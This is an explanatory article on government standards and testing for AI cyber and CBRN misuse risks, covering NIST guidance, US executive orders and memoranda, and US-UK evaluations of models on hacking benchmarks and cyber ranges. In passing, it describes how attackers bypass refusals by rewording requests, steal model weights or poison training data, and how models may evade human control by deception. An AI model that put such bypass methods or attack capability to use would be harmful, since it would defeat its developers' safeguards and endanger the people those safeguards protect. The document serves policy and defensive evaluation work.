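# Government technical standards for AI-related cyber and CBRN risks

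## What government standards for AI cyber and CBRN risks are

Government standards for AI cyber and CBRN risks are documents in which public bodies set out how to measure and limit two dangers from artificial intelligence (AI): cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A technical standard is a written specification that others can apply and be checked against. It is voluntary unless a law, contract or funding rule requires it. The main concern is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

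US federal documents have used the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" since 29 September 2026, so "SI" in recent American titles means AI.

### The two dangers

The cyber risk is that a model could find flaws in software and exploit them, either by itself or for a person who could not have managed alone. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second public draft, gives guidelines on this risk for general-purpose models that people could misuse. The institute, then the AI-testing unit of the US standards agency NIST, described three ways a model could contribute to attacks. It could automate slow work, so that the same attacker hits more targets. It could make each attempt more likely to succeed, for instance by finding the kind of previously unknown flaws that now sell for high prices. It could also help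 beginners, so that more people carry out attacks.

In the institute's example of automation, a model takes over a task that fills 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can make 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many in the same period. If harm grows in proportion, the model adds a quarter to the harm that kind of attack already did. The institute did not expect real figures to match this calculation exactly. The increase could be smaller if each further target is harder to break into than the last, or larger if attacks that take less work draw in new attackers.

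The CBRN risk is that a model helps someone make, obtain or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Unlike a cyber attack, this takes more than a computer. For chemical and biological weapons, the institute sorted the obstacles into three types. Technical obstacles include lacking the hands-on skill to synthesise an agent or work out why an experiment failed. Operational obstacles include getting equipment, materials and money, and passing suppliers' customer checks. Motivational obstacles include fear of discovery. A model can explain a method or diagnose a failed experiment, but it cannot supply the laboratory. Controls on dangerous materials may affect the risk more than the model does.

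For both dangers, the institute was interested in what a model adds, since a search engine or an ordinary hacking tool may already give the same help. This difference is usually called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources alone. A lone actor with little training has more to gain from a model than a professional laboratory, which may be able to make a known pathogen without any AI.

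### Misuse of AI and attacks on AI

A person who uses a working AI model to help with a cyberattack or a weapon is misusing it against someone else. The security of AI systems is a separate matter, because there the AI system is the target. An attacker might corrupt the data a model learns from, craft an input that the model misreads, or extract private information from it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a NIST draft, classifies such attacks by when in a system's life they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a May 2026 meeting, also separates attacks on AI systems from harms caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

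People often confuse the two, partly because some documents cover both. For example, NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile has three parts, on securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Crowell's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, describes the draft.

An attack on a model can also enable misuse. Someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are in effect the model itself) can run it without the developer's monitoring. Rewording a forbidden request may also get an answer from a model trained to refuse it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore made protection from unauthorised access one of its seven objectives for managing misuse. It considered this especially relevant to cyber risks, since people who want to use a model for hacking may be able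 to gain access to it by hacking.

### From guidance to binding rule

Guidance, the weakest instrument, is official advice on good practice that isn't binding by itself. For example, developers may meet the seven objectives in the institute's draft guidance on misuse in whatever way they judge appropriate and proportionate to the risk.

A voluntary standard is more definite because a company can adopt it and others can check whether it has. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which Crowell describes as a widely used standard, groups security measures under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

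Standards have more force when they are a condition of funding or purchase. A company can still ignore them, but it would lose the grant or contract. The Pentagon, for instance, has often required compliance with NIST's cybersecurity standards.

A binding rule applies to everyone within its scope, whether or not they want government money. The US arms-export regulations are one example. The institute warned developers that the section on chemical and biological agents may affect what, where and how they can communicate about their AI tests.

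*Circular No. A-119*, the White House Office of Management and Budget's policy on standards, defines a standard broadly. The definition covers terminology, test methods and sampling procedures as well as product specifications, though not codes of ethics, so a taxonomy of attacks or a method for measuring uplift can count. Conformity assessment is the separate process of showing that a product or supplier meets a standard. It ranges from the supplier's own declaration to testing, inspection and certification. A strict standard that lets suppliers declare their own compliance may constrain them less than a modest one that requires outside inspection.

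The series a NIST document belongs to roughly indicates its standing. In NIST's *Publications* catalogue, Federal Information Processing Standards are security standards. Special Publications contain guidelines, recommendations and technical specifications, while Interagency or Internal Reports contain research findings. The attack taxonomy is a Special Publication.

### How NIST and ISO write their documents

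NIST often asks the public for information before drafting any text. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reported one such request in August 2026, about the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public catalogue of software flaws. The agency wants to adapt the database to research that uses AI to find them.

NIST staff then write a draft, sometimes with outsiders. People from a university, a company and Britain's AI Security Institute helped write the attack taxonomy. NIST publishes the draft and takes comments for a fixed period from outsiders, who have no vote. The period was 39 days for the attack taxonomy, from 9 November to 18 December 2026, and 90 days for NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), ending on 22 February 2027. NIST then revises the text and issues it as final or as another draft. The misuse guidelines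 went to a second round of comments, which ran until 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, adopts standards by vote. It first holds a three-month ballot on whether to take up a topic. A simple majority of the responsible committee's participating members must approve, and at least five must actively support the work and nominate experts. Drafts are then written by a working group of members who act as independent experts, not as national delegates, and who revise the text until they agree. Next, the parent committee comments and votes on the draft, though this stage is optional according to an ISO handbook for its committees (ISO, 2020).

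All of ISO's member bodies then get three months to vote on the draft, followed by a two-month yes-or-no vote on the final version. Each time, two-thirds of the committee's participating members must be in favour, and the text can be sent back if more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If every ballot in the process is held, voting alone takes eight months. According to the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, other standards bodies also draft, vote and redraft, although some show drafts only to members or a selected group.

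The European bodies CEN and CENELEC likewise depend on votes by national members. The European system differs in its use of harmonised standards. Once the EU has cited one in support of a law, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with that law.

NIST can publish sooner than ISO, but without anyone else's formal agreement. Its Zero Drafts project is meant to combine some of that speed with some of the formal agreement. NIST issues a concept paper, writes a draft, revises it through rounds of public comment and gives the result to a standards body, which may still change it. The pilot covers documentation of models and datasets and a general framework for testing AI, neither of which is specific to cyber or CBRN risks. The project began in early 2025, and NIST released the full documentation draft in July 2026. Even this accelerated route took more than a year to produce a full public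 draft, and the standards body's own process comes after that.

### How a voluntary text gains force

American law favours standards like ISO's. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to adopt voluntary consensus standards wherever possible instead of writing their own, according to NIST's *Key Federal Law and Policy Documents*. OMB defines these as standards from bodies that have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process and a right of appeal, and that reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. A NIST guideline does not qualify because NIST alone decides the wording.

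As an exception, an agency may use another text or write its own where no suitable consensus standard exists. It may also pass over an existing consensus standard that would be unlawful or impractical for its purpose, but it must report why if it uses a government standard instead. For AI misuse, where methods are still unsettled, agencies could easily end up relying on this exception most of the time.

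Under OMB's definition, an agency "uses" a standard when it includes the text, or a reference to it, in a contract, a regulation or some other part of its work. Including a voluntary standard in a contract or regulation makes it binding on the supplier or the regulated company. OMB also tells agencies that mainly empirical standards for terminology, measurement or testing will ordinarily need less scrutiny before they enter a regulation than standards based on less objective factors. This may favour test methods over, for example, a rule on how much risk is acceptable.

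Congress can start this process without choosing a specific standard. For example, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directed the Pentagon to create a security assessment framework for the AI it buys. Crowell expects the Pentagon to consider NIST's AI guidance when it writes the framework, including the Cyber AI Profile, which is not currently binding. A legislature can also cite standards directly, as the EU does with harmonised standards.

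Courts offer a less formal route. If a company loses customers' data in an attack, the customers may sue and argue that it failed to take reasonable care, and a published government guideline is a convenient measure of reasonable care. Crowell thinks plaintiffs and regulators may come to use the Cyber AI Profile this way. The firm made this forecast while the profile was a preliminary draft, and it cites no ruling in support.

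### Why governments handle the two dangers differently

Testers can measure much of a model's cyber skill directly, but they have no comparable test for biological weapons. They can give the model a program with a known flaw, or an isolated imitation of a company's network, and see whether it breaks in. Such a test need not harm anyone, and a computer can often score it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute cautioned that automatic tests of social engineering (deceiving people into giving access) were less mature, and that puzzles from hacking contests are smaller and simpler than real software.

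Cybersecurity also has a large public community of defenders, who have for years published catalogues of attackers' methods, descriptions of how intrusions unfold and estimates of what attacks cost. The institute advised developers to build on this work and, where possible, to publish their own risk estimates so that outside experts could correct them. Secrecy can hinder defenders because they ask for much the same things as attackers. A request to find flaws in code may come from a thief or from the programmer who has to fix them. As one remedy, the institute suggested releasing a capable model to verified defenders first, though it cautioned that many organisations are slow to install fixes and that some old systems can no longer receive them.

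The most faithful test for chemical and biological weapons would be to make the agent, which is dangerous and may be illegal. Testers therefore use substitutes, such as synthesizing a harmless virus with similar technical demands, and need experts to judge how far success with the substitute indicates success with the actual agent. Few attacks have occurred, so a baseline is hard to estimate. The necessary knowledge is often closely guarded, so a developer may neither have nor be able to reach experts who can assess the risk, while government bodies hold sensitive information about past incidents and potential attackers.

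Publishing a detailed account of how a model could help someone carry out a poisoning would itself help poisoners. The institute suggested that developers could publish their general methods, their broad categories of attacker and how they chose their experts. It thought that details of specific pathogens, routes to acquiring an agent and attack scenarios might be better shared only with a limited group. A public standard can therefore describe how to run a test while the test's contents stay restricted. The misuse draft has appendices on chemical and biological risks and on cyber risks, but none on nuclear or radiological risks.

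The contrast is one of degree. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government also measures the cyber capability of models against a classified threshold. But much cyber work can go on in public, whereas CBRN work depends on specialists in weapons, health and intelligence agencies, and so responsibility in the United States is spread over several bodies:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the standards agency in the Commerce Department and has no regulatory role.
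- CAISI is NIST's centre for testing AI models, known as the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and as CAISSI since autumn 2026.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) handles signals intelligence and the security of classified systems.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal systems and advises the operators of critical infrastructure.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, keeps the country's nuclear weapons knowledge.
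- The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the White House's science office.

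## How US agencies were given their duties, 2023 to 2025

The division of work among US agencies comes mostly from two documents that President Joe Biden signed. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 14110, 30 October 2023) gave agencies dozens of tasks with deadlines. A national security memorandum of October 2024 specified which agency would test AI models for which danger. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but left the memorandum in force until June 2026.

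### Executive Order 14110

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind companies only where Congress has already given the executive that power. Most of Biden's order on AI concerned what agencies should write or study. The part that bound companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supply for national defence.

The order's main term was "dual-use foundation model". This meant a model that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and performed, or could perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Examples were models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use CBRN weapons, models that automatically find and exploit software flaws across many targets, and models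 that evade human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

NIST's main deadline was 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order. By then, it had to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for red teaming, in which experts act as adversaries to find what a system can be made to do (Federal Register, 2023). It also had to start work on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The red-teaming guidelines excluded AI in national security systems.

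The Energy Department had the same deadline for a plan to build its own testing tools. These had to cover at least nuclear, biological and chemical threats, the spread of nuclear weapons, and threats to critical infrastructure and energy security. Biden also wanted the tools to assess "near-term extrapolations" of current systems, so that the next model would not make the tools outdated. The department had to carry out the plan only as far as its existing funds allowed.

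The Department of Homeland Security had until 27 April 2024 to assess how people might misuse AI to develop CBRN weapons. Its report to the president had to include recommendations on regulating the training, release or use of the riskiest models. By the same date, the department had to work NIST's general framework for AI risk into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water. White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps towards making some or all of those guidelines mandatory. This was the order's most direct way of turning voluntary guidance into binding rules. Homeland Security and the Pentagon also had to run pilot projects that used AI to find and fix flaws in government software.

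Two further duties concerned biology. The Pentagon had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, and OSTP had to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Federal data officers had to draft guidelines for checking whether releasing government data could help someone build CBRN weapons or autonomous hacking tools.

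The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require developers of potential dual-use foundation models to report three kinds of information: their training plans and how they secured them, who held the models' weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red teaming. Until NIST's guidance on red teaming was ready, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software exploits, self-replication and the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, but they did not have to run any. Reporting could therefore start before a standard existed, but one company's results might not be comparable with another's.

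Until Commerce could define better criteria, the order set reporting thresholds based on computing power. The general threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations over a model's training. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it was 10²³. Companies also had to report any cluster of machines in one data centre that had fast internal connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, a cluster with that capacity would reach the general training threshold in about eleven and a half days and the biological one in just under 17 minutes.

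The order does not explain the lower figure. Specialised biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so a threshold meant for chatbots would probably have missed them. Computing power is useful as a threshold because a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But it is a rough guide to danger. The U.S. AI Safety Institute later wrote that computing power has an uncertain relationship to a model's capabilities and potential for misuse.

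Commerce also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. In September 2024 it proposed a regulation to make developers' own reports routine, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

### The memorandum of October 2024

The order gave several agencies overlapping work. Homeland Security had to study CBRN misuse, Energy had to build tests for much of it, and NIST had to write guidance on testing in general. The order also called for a proposed national security memorandum by late July 2024. Biden signed the memorandum, later known as NSM-25, on 24 October. In it, the White House said it was clarifying agencies' "respective roles and responsibilities", which the table shows.

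| Duty | Lead agency | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before release, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | U.S. AI Safety Institute, within NIST | Seek to test at least two models by 22 April 2025 |
| Classified testing of models' ability to aid cyberattacks | NSA, through its AI Security Center | Build the capability by 21 February 2025 |
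| Nuclear and radiological testing, classified and unclassified | Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | Seek to build the capability by 21 February 2025; complete first evaluations by 22 April 2025 |
| Classified chemical and biological testing | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute jointly | Produce a roadmap by 22 May 2025; Energy to start a pilot project by 21 July 2025 |
| Guidance for developers on testing and managing misuse | U.S. AI Safety Institute | 22 April 2025 |
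| Applying that guidance to critical infrastructure | CISA | Continuing |

Any agency that tested a model had to send the results to the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would normally tell the developer and recommend a remedy, so companies did not have to deal separately with half a dozen agencies. The institute also had to report to the president every year on what the tests had found, whether the remedies worked and how good the testing methods were. It had no part in deciding whether US intelligence agencies or the military should use a particular model.

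NNSA had the most detailed instructions. It needed facilities that could handle both secret weapons data and companies' private models, automated tests it could update regularly, and a way for human experts to question a model. It had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model at a suitable level of classification. Where appropriate, it also had to test a version with extra training or other changes that might bring out more of the model's ability. The day after Biden signed, the Department of Energy said in *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) that it and NNSA were leading work to understand and reduce AI's risks to national security.

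Arrangements for classified chemical and biological tests were much weaker, although Executive Order 14110 had singled out biological weapons as the main CBRN concern. Three agencies shared the task, and they first had to produce a roadmap for future tests. Testing how well an AI system can help make a pathogen may look to other countries like weapons development, so the roadmap had to include safeguards against that misunderstanding.

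The system also relied on companies' consent. The memorandum described the institute's tests as voluntary and made its first target "subject to private sector cooperation". Developers gave access to their models under agreements. The timing was also awkward, because all the deadlines in the table fell after Biden left office.

In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to bring the agencies together. In a March 2026 briefing for its outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed the members as CAISI (the chair), Homeland Security (including CISA), Energy, the Pentagon, NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The members use one another's specialists to test models and pass the findings to national security officials. The taskforce made it practical for the institute to act as a hub, since NIST could hardly have hired its own weapons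 scientists and code-breakers.

### NIST AI 800-1

NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, was the guidance for developers that both of Biden's documents required. The institute published a first draft in July 2024, the month of the order's deadline, and a second on 15 January 2025. The second draft divides its seven objectives into 20 practices and lists, for each practice, records that a company could keep to show what it had done.

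The first objective is to identify possible misuse before training the model. The developer starts with "proxy models", released models of similar ability, and looks at how people have misused them. It then writes threat profiles, each setting out who might attack, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model would help with, and the resulting harm. A criminal gang and a foreign government might make different use of a model's ability to find software flaws, so they would get separate profiles. For each profile, the developer estimates the likelihood and the damage, compared with what the attacker could already do using other tools.

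Under the second objective, the developer plans which safeguards each expected capability will need, and allows time and money for them. The third objective is to protect the model from unauthorised access, including by the company's own staff. The institute suggests, for example, requiring two people to approve access to the weights. Its strictest advice is that a company should not develop a model whose safety depends on secrecy unless it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and should change or halt development if that risk grows.

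The fourth objective, measurement, starts with cheap automated tests. If a model fails even simple tasks related to an attack, that is some evidence it lacks the dangerous ability. If it passes, or the result is unclear, the developer moves on to slower and more realistic tests. Testers should try to get the model's best performance by improving prompts, adding software tools or training it further. They should also allow for attackers with more time and money than they have.

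The practice on red teaming calls for any harmless substitute for the real task to be at least as easy as that task. If a red team fails at such a substitute, a similar attacker would probably fail at the real attack too, whereas failure at a harder substitute would be weaker evidence of this. The red team also needs as much information about the system as an attacker would have, and should have no stake in the model passing.

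Under the fifth objective, the developer adds safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. If that risk is still too high, the developer should consider delaying or limiting the release. The institute also suggested a "margin of safety", because attackers keep learning how to get around safeguards after a model is released. The margin should be larger for more severe or less certain risks.

The last two objectives mostly concern the period after release. Developers should watch for misuse, rehearse their response to urgent cases and pay outsiders who report weaknesses. They should promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a model in good faith. They should also publish regular reports on their tests and safeguards, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

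### How the second draft differed

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. According to its summary of the changes, NIST added three appendices, on measurement methods, chemical and biological risks, and cyber risks, and more advice for companies other than the original developer, such as cloud providers. It also emphasised comparison with existing tools and made the text more suitable for open models, whose weights anyone can download. The objective on "model theft", which matters little to a company that gives its weights away, became one on unauthorised access, with "if necessary" in the title.

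The summary left out a change that may matter more. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised each company to decide in advance what level of misuse risk it considered unacceptable, with a threshold for every threat profile. In the second draft, the Institute instead advised companies to match capabilities to suitable safeguards, while still considering their tolerance for risk and justifying their choices. An outsider can check whether a company has crossed a threshold it wrote down beforehand, but whether its safeguards are suitable is more open to argument.

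Industry groups had pressed for more flexibility. The SIIA, an American trade association for software and information companies, argued that NIST should acknowledge that methods for measuring misuse risk were still poor, and should label practices that lacked technical guidance "aspirational". NIST did not adopt that label for practices, but it added a note that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities that favours open models, said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

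The guidelines do not cover smaller models built for a single field, such as biology, although Biden had set the lower reporting threshold to catch models trained on biological sequences. A company with such a model might therefore have had to report to Commerce even though NIST had written no guidance on misuse for that kind of model.

The memorandum's deadline for the guidance, NIST AI 800-1, came only 38 days after the second round of comments closed, and no final version followed. In its March 2026 briefing, NIST listed later documents in the same series (AI 800-2 on automated tests, AI 800-3 on statistics and AI 800-4 on monitoring after release) but not AI 800-1.

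### The reversal of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on 20 January 2025, and NIST's page about it, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, now gives little more than that date. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. He told his advisers on science, national security, and AI and cryptocurrency to review everything that agencies had done under the old order, according to the Federal Register (2025). Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of promoting American leadership in AI. He also asked for an action plan.

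The revocation ended the instructions but did not automatically withdraw guidelines that agencies had already published. NIST's work on AI also had a separate legal basis in the National AI Initiative Act, which NIST had cited, along with the order and the memorandum, as grounds for AI 800-1. NIST could therefore have finished the document if the new administration had wanted it to.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, when NIST was preparing to dismiss employees on probation, who are mostly recent hires. NIST had dismissed some by March. The cuts threatened an unusually large share of the institute's staff because it was only about a year old.

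In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that censorship and regulation had long been disguised as national security, and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI was still to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Lutnick also told it to examine foreign AI systems and oppose what he considered burdensome regulation of American companies by foreign governments.

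In March 2026, NIST described CAISI's priorities as spreading the use of AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, following competition with China, helping to deploy American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. Testing for dangerous capabilities fits under the last two, but it was no longer CAISI's main purpose.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. NIST counted more than 90 recommended actions in it, over 25 of which named NIST. The plan called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, working with their developers and with agencies that had expertise in cyber and CBRN risks. CAISI was also to "build, maintain, and update as necessary" tests related to national security. These tasks resembled those in Biden's memorandum, but the plan divided them up less precisely and did not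 set comparable deadlines.

NIST's new tasks included studying Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and helping to create technical standards for high-security AI data centres. It was also to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework.

### Which duties survived

Voluntary testing survived best. According to NIST, CAISI was still assessing models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and chairing TRAINS in March 2026. TRAINS included every agency that had a leading role in classified testing under Biden's memorandum. NIST also kept writing guidance, but more about how to run a valid test than about what a company should do about a dangerous result. AI 800-2, for example, covers how to make automated evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible.

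Trump's revocation of the order ended its compulsory parts. Commerce no longer had an instruction to collect developers' reports, and the computing thresholds no longer applied. The White House also lost its mandate to make the guidelines for critical infrastructure binding. The revocation mattered less for most of the one-off tasks, such as Homeland Security's CBRN report, because they had deadlines in 2024. DNA screening policy developed separately, through its own framework and later orders.

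After the 2024 election, LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, wrote that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day. But it noted that national security policy tends to carry over between administrations and that parts of the memorandum fitted the approach of Trump's first term. Trump left it in place for more than 16 months, so it was formally in force on every deadline in the table, although that is not evidence that agencies met them. TRAINS is the best public evidence that the memorandum's division of work continued in practice.

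The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, replaced Biden's NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The new memorandum deals mainly with AI that the military and intelligence agencies use themselves. It gives NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing such systems, and it gives NIST and CAISI no role. Biden had kept the government's own use of AI separate from the institute's tests of commercial models. CAISI could continue those tests after NSM-25 was replaced, but the presidential document that had assigned them was no longer in force.

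By then the administration had become more worried about frontier models. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) describes the new memorandum and Executive Order 14409, issued three days earlier, as a turn towards caution after an initial period of relative freedom for AI companies. The order began a separate system for testing cyber capability.

### Burden and lost expertise

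The Trump administration argued that the old system slowed down the people who needed AI. In NSPM-11, the White House blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for making the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. It added in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), that Biden's memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". Lutnick similarly argued that standards had held back companies.

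Some of these criticisms apply to the work on cyber and CBRN risks, but more to some parts of it than others. Commerce's reporting rule imposed a legal duty on developers, and the plan to make infrastructure guidelines binding could have imposed many more. SIIA's complaint gives some support to the charge that the government was getting ahead of the science. But developers could decline the institute's tests and ignore AI 800-1 without penalty. The complaints about ideology and single suppliers concern how the government buys and uses AI. They are not reasons to stop testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent, and the administration kept that kind of testing.

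Critics were more concerned about losing staff than about documents. Jason Green-Lowe, then head of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, warned in February 2025 that the expected dismissals would severely damage the government's ability to research AI safety just when it most needed the expertise. Companies might not be able to fill the gap, because a developer may have no access to weapons specialists, as the institute had noted.

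Much of the weapons expertise, however, had always been outside NIST, in the national laboratories, NSA and other agencies, which stayed in TRAINS. NIST could have lost the smaller group who knew how to test AI models and could turn a weapons expert's question into a sound experiment. CAISI kept enough of that skill to go on publishing evaluations and test methods, so the worst fears did not come true. But hiring was still a problem more than a year after the dismissals. At the end of its March 2026 briefing, NIST asked its advisers how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster.

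## How governments test models for dangerous capabilities, 2024 to 2026

Most published government test results come from CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They agreed in April 2024 to test models together. By the end of that year, according to UK AISI, they had published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Far stronger models have since replaced both, but the exercise still matters as a precedent because two competing companies each let two governments examine a model before its release.

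Testers mostly ask a model questions, set it hacking tasks, try to break its safeguards, or compare people who have the model with people who do not.

### Question sets

Question sets are the cheapest method. Testers put hundreds of questions to a model and a computer marks the answers, so the test is easy to repeat on each new release. The share of correct answers means little on its own, so testers usually compare it with the score of an older model or of human experts who took the same test.

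UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models had overtaken experts with doctorates in chemistry and biology at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out what had gone wrong in an experiment. In October 2026, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it made in partnership with CAISI (by then CAISSI). American agencies can use it to help assess the risk a model poses in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

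A good score on questions shows knowledge, which is only part of what a weapon-maker needs. The score may also be too high, because a model may have seen public questions and their answers during training. CAISI checked for inflated scores when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier. On nine benchmarks that CAISI selected, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

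V4 trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by much more on a private test than on a public one. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Leaked answers could explain some of the difference, but the two tests also require different skills. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 did badly.

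CAISI's job includes following competition with China, which gives readers a reason to check its findings on Chinese models for bias. But its findings have not all favoured American companies. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models performed worse and cost more than American ones, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI borrows item response theory from the marking of school exams. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and chooses the values that best fit the results. The chance that the model solves the task is then

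p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI converts abilities to a points scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4's odds of success on any given task. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

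CAISI's overall score gives equal weight to five fields, including mathematics and abstract reasoning, so it does not measure how dangerous a model is. A model that is average in most fields but unusually good at hacking could get an ordinary overall score.

Experts disagree about how much of a test to publish. Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that safety benchmarks must be public and interpretable. Public tests let outsiders check the work, but developers can also train on them, deliberately or by accident. A classified benchmark, such as the one US agencies use for cyber capability, avoids much of that problem, but outsiders cannot judge its quality.

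### Cyber tasks and ranges

Automated cyber tests require a model to do the work rather than describe it. UK AISI has a suite of 96 tasks, each testing a specific skill, such as finding flaws or working out what a program does without its source code. It uses 70 of them to compare models over time. Of these, 18 suit a technical person with little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with more than ten years' experience.

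UK AISI also uses human working time as a baseline, estimating how long a person would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded even the faster trend by a wide margin. The institute could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump, partly because the best models were starting to exceed what the test suite could measure, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

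In July 2026 the US and UK governments jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model is given a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code it chooses on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never reached the last and most serious stage, which the best models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. ExploitBench doesn't test whether a model can find the flaws itself.

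A cyber range is an imitation network in which a model must carry out a whole attack. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once, which might worry a defender more than its average. The two best models in earlier tests had done so in six and seven attempts out of ten. Before the Kimi K3 test, a newer version of Claude Mythos had become the first model to complete all of UK AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026).

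These ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network. Nobody defends them, there is no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure there is a route through. A model that completes one can probably attack a small, poorly defended network once it has a way in, but this doesn't show that it could attack a bank with a security team. When a model stalls, testers may not be able to tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

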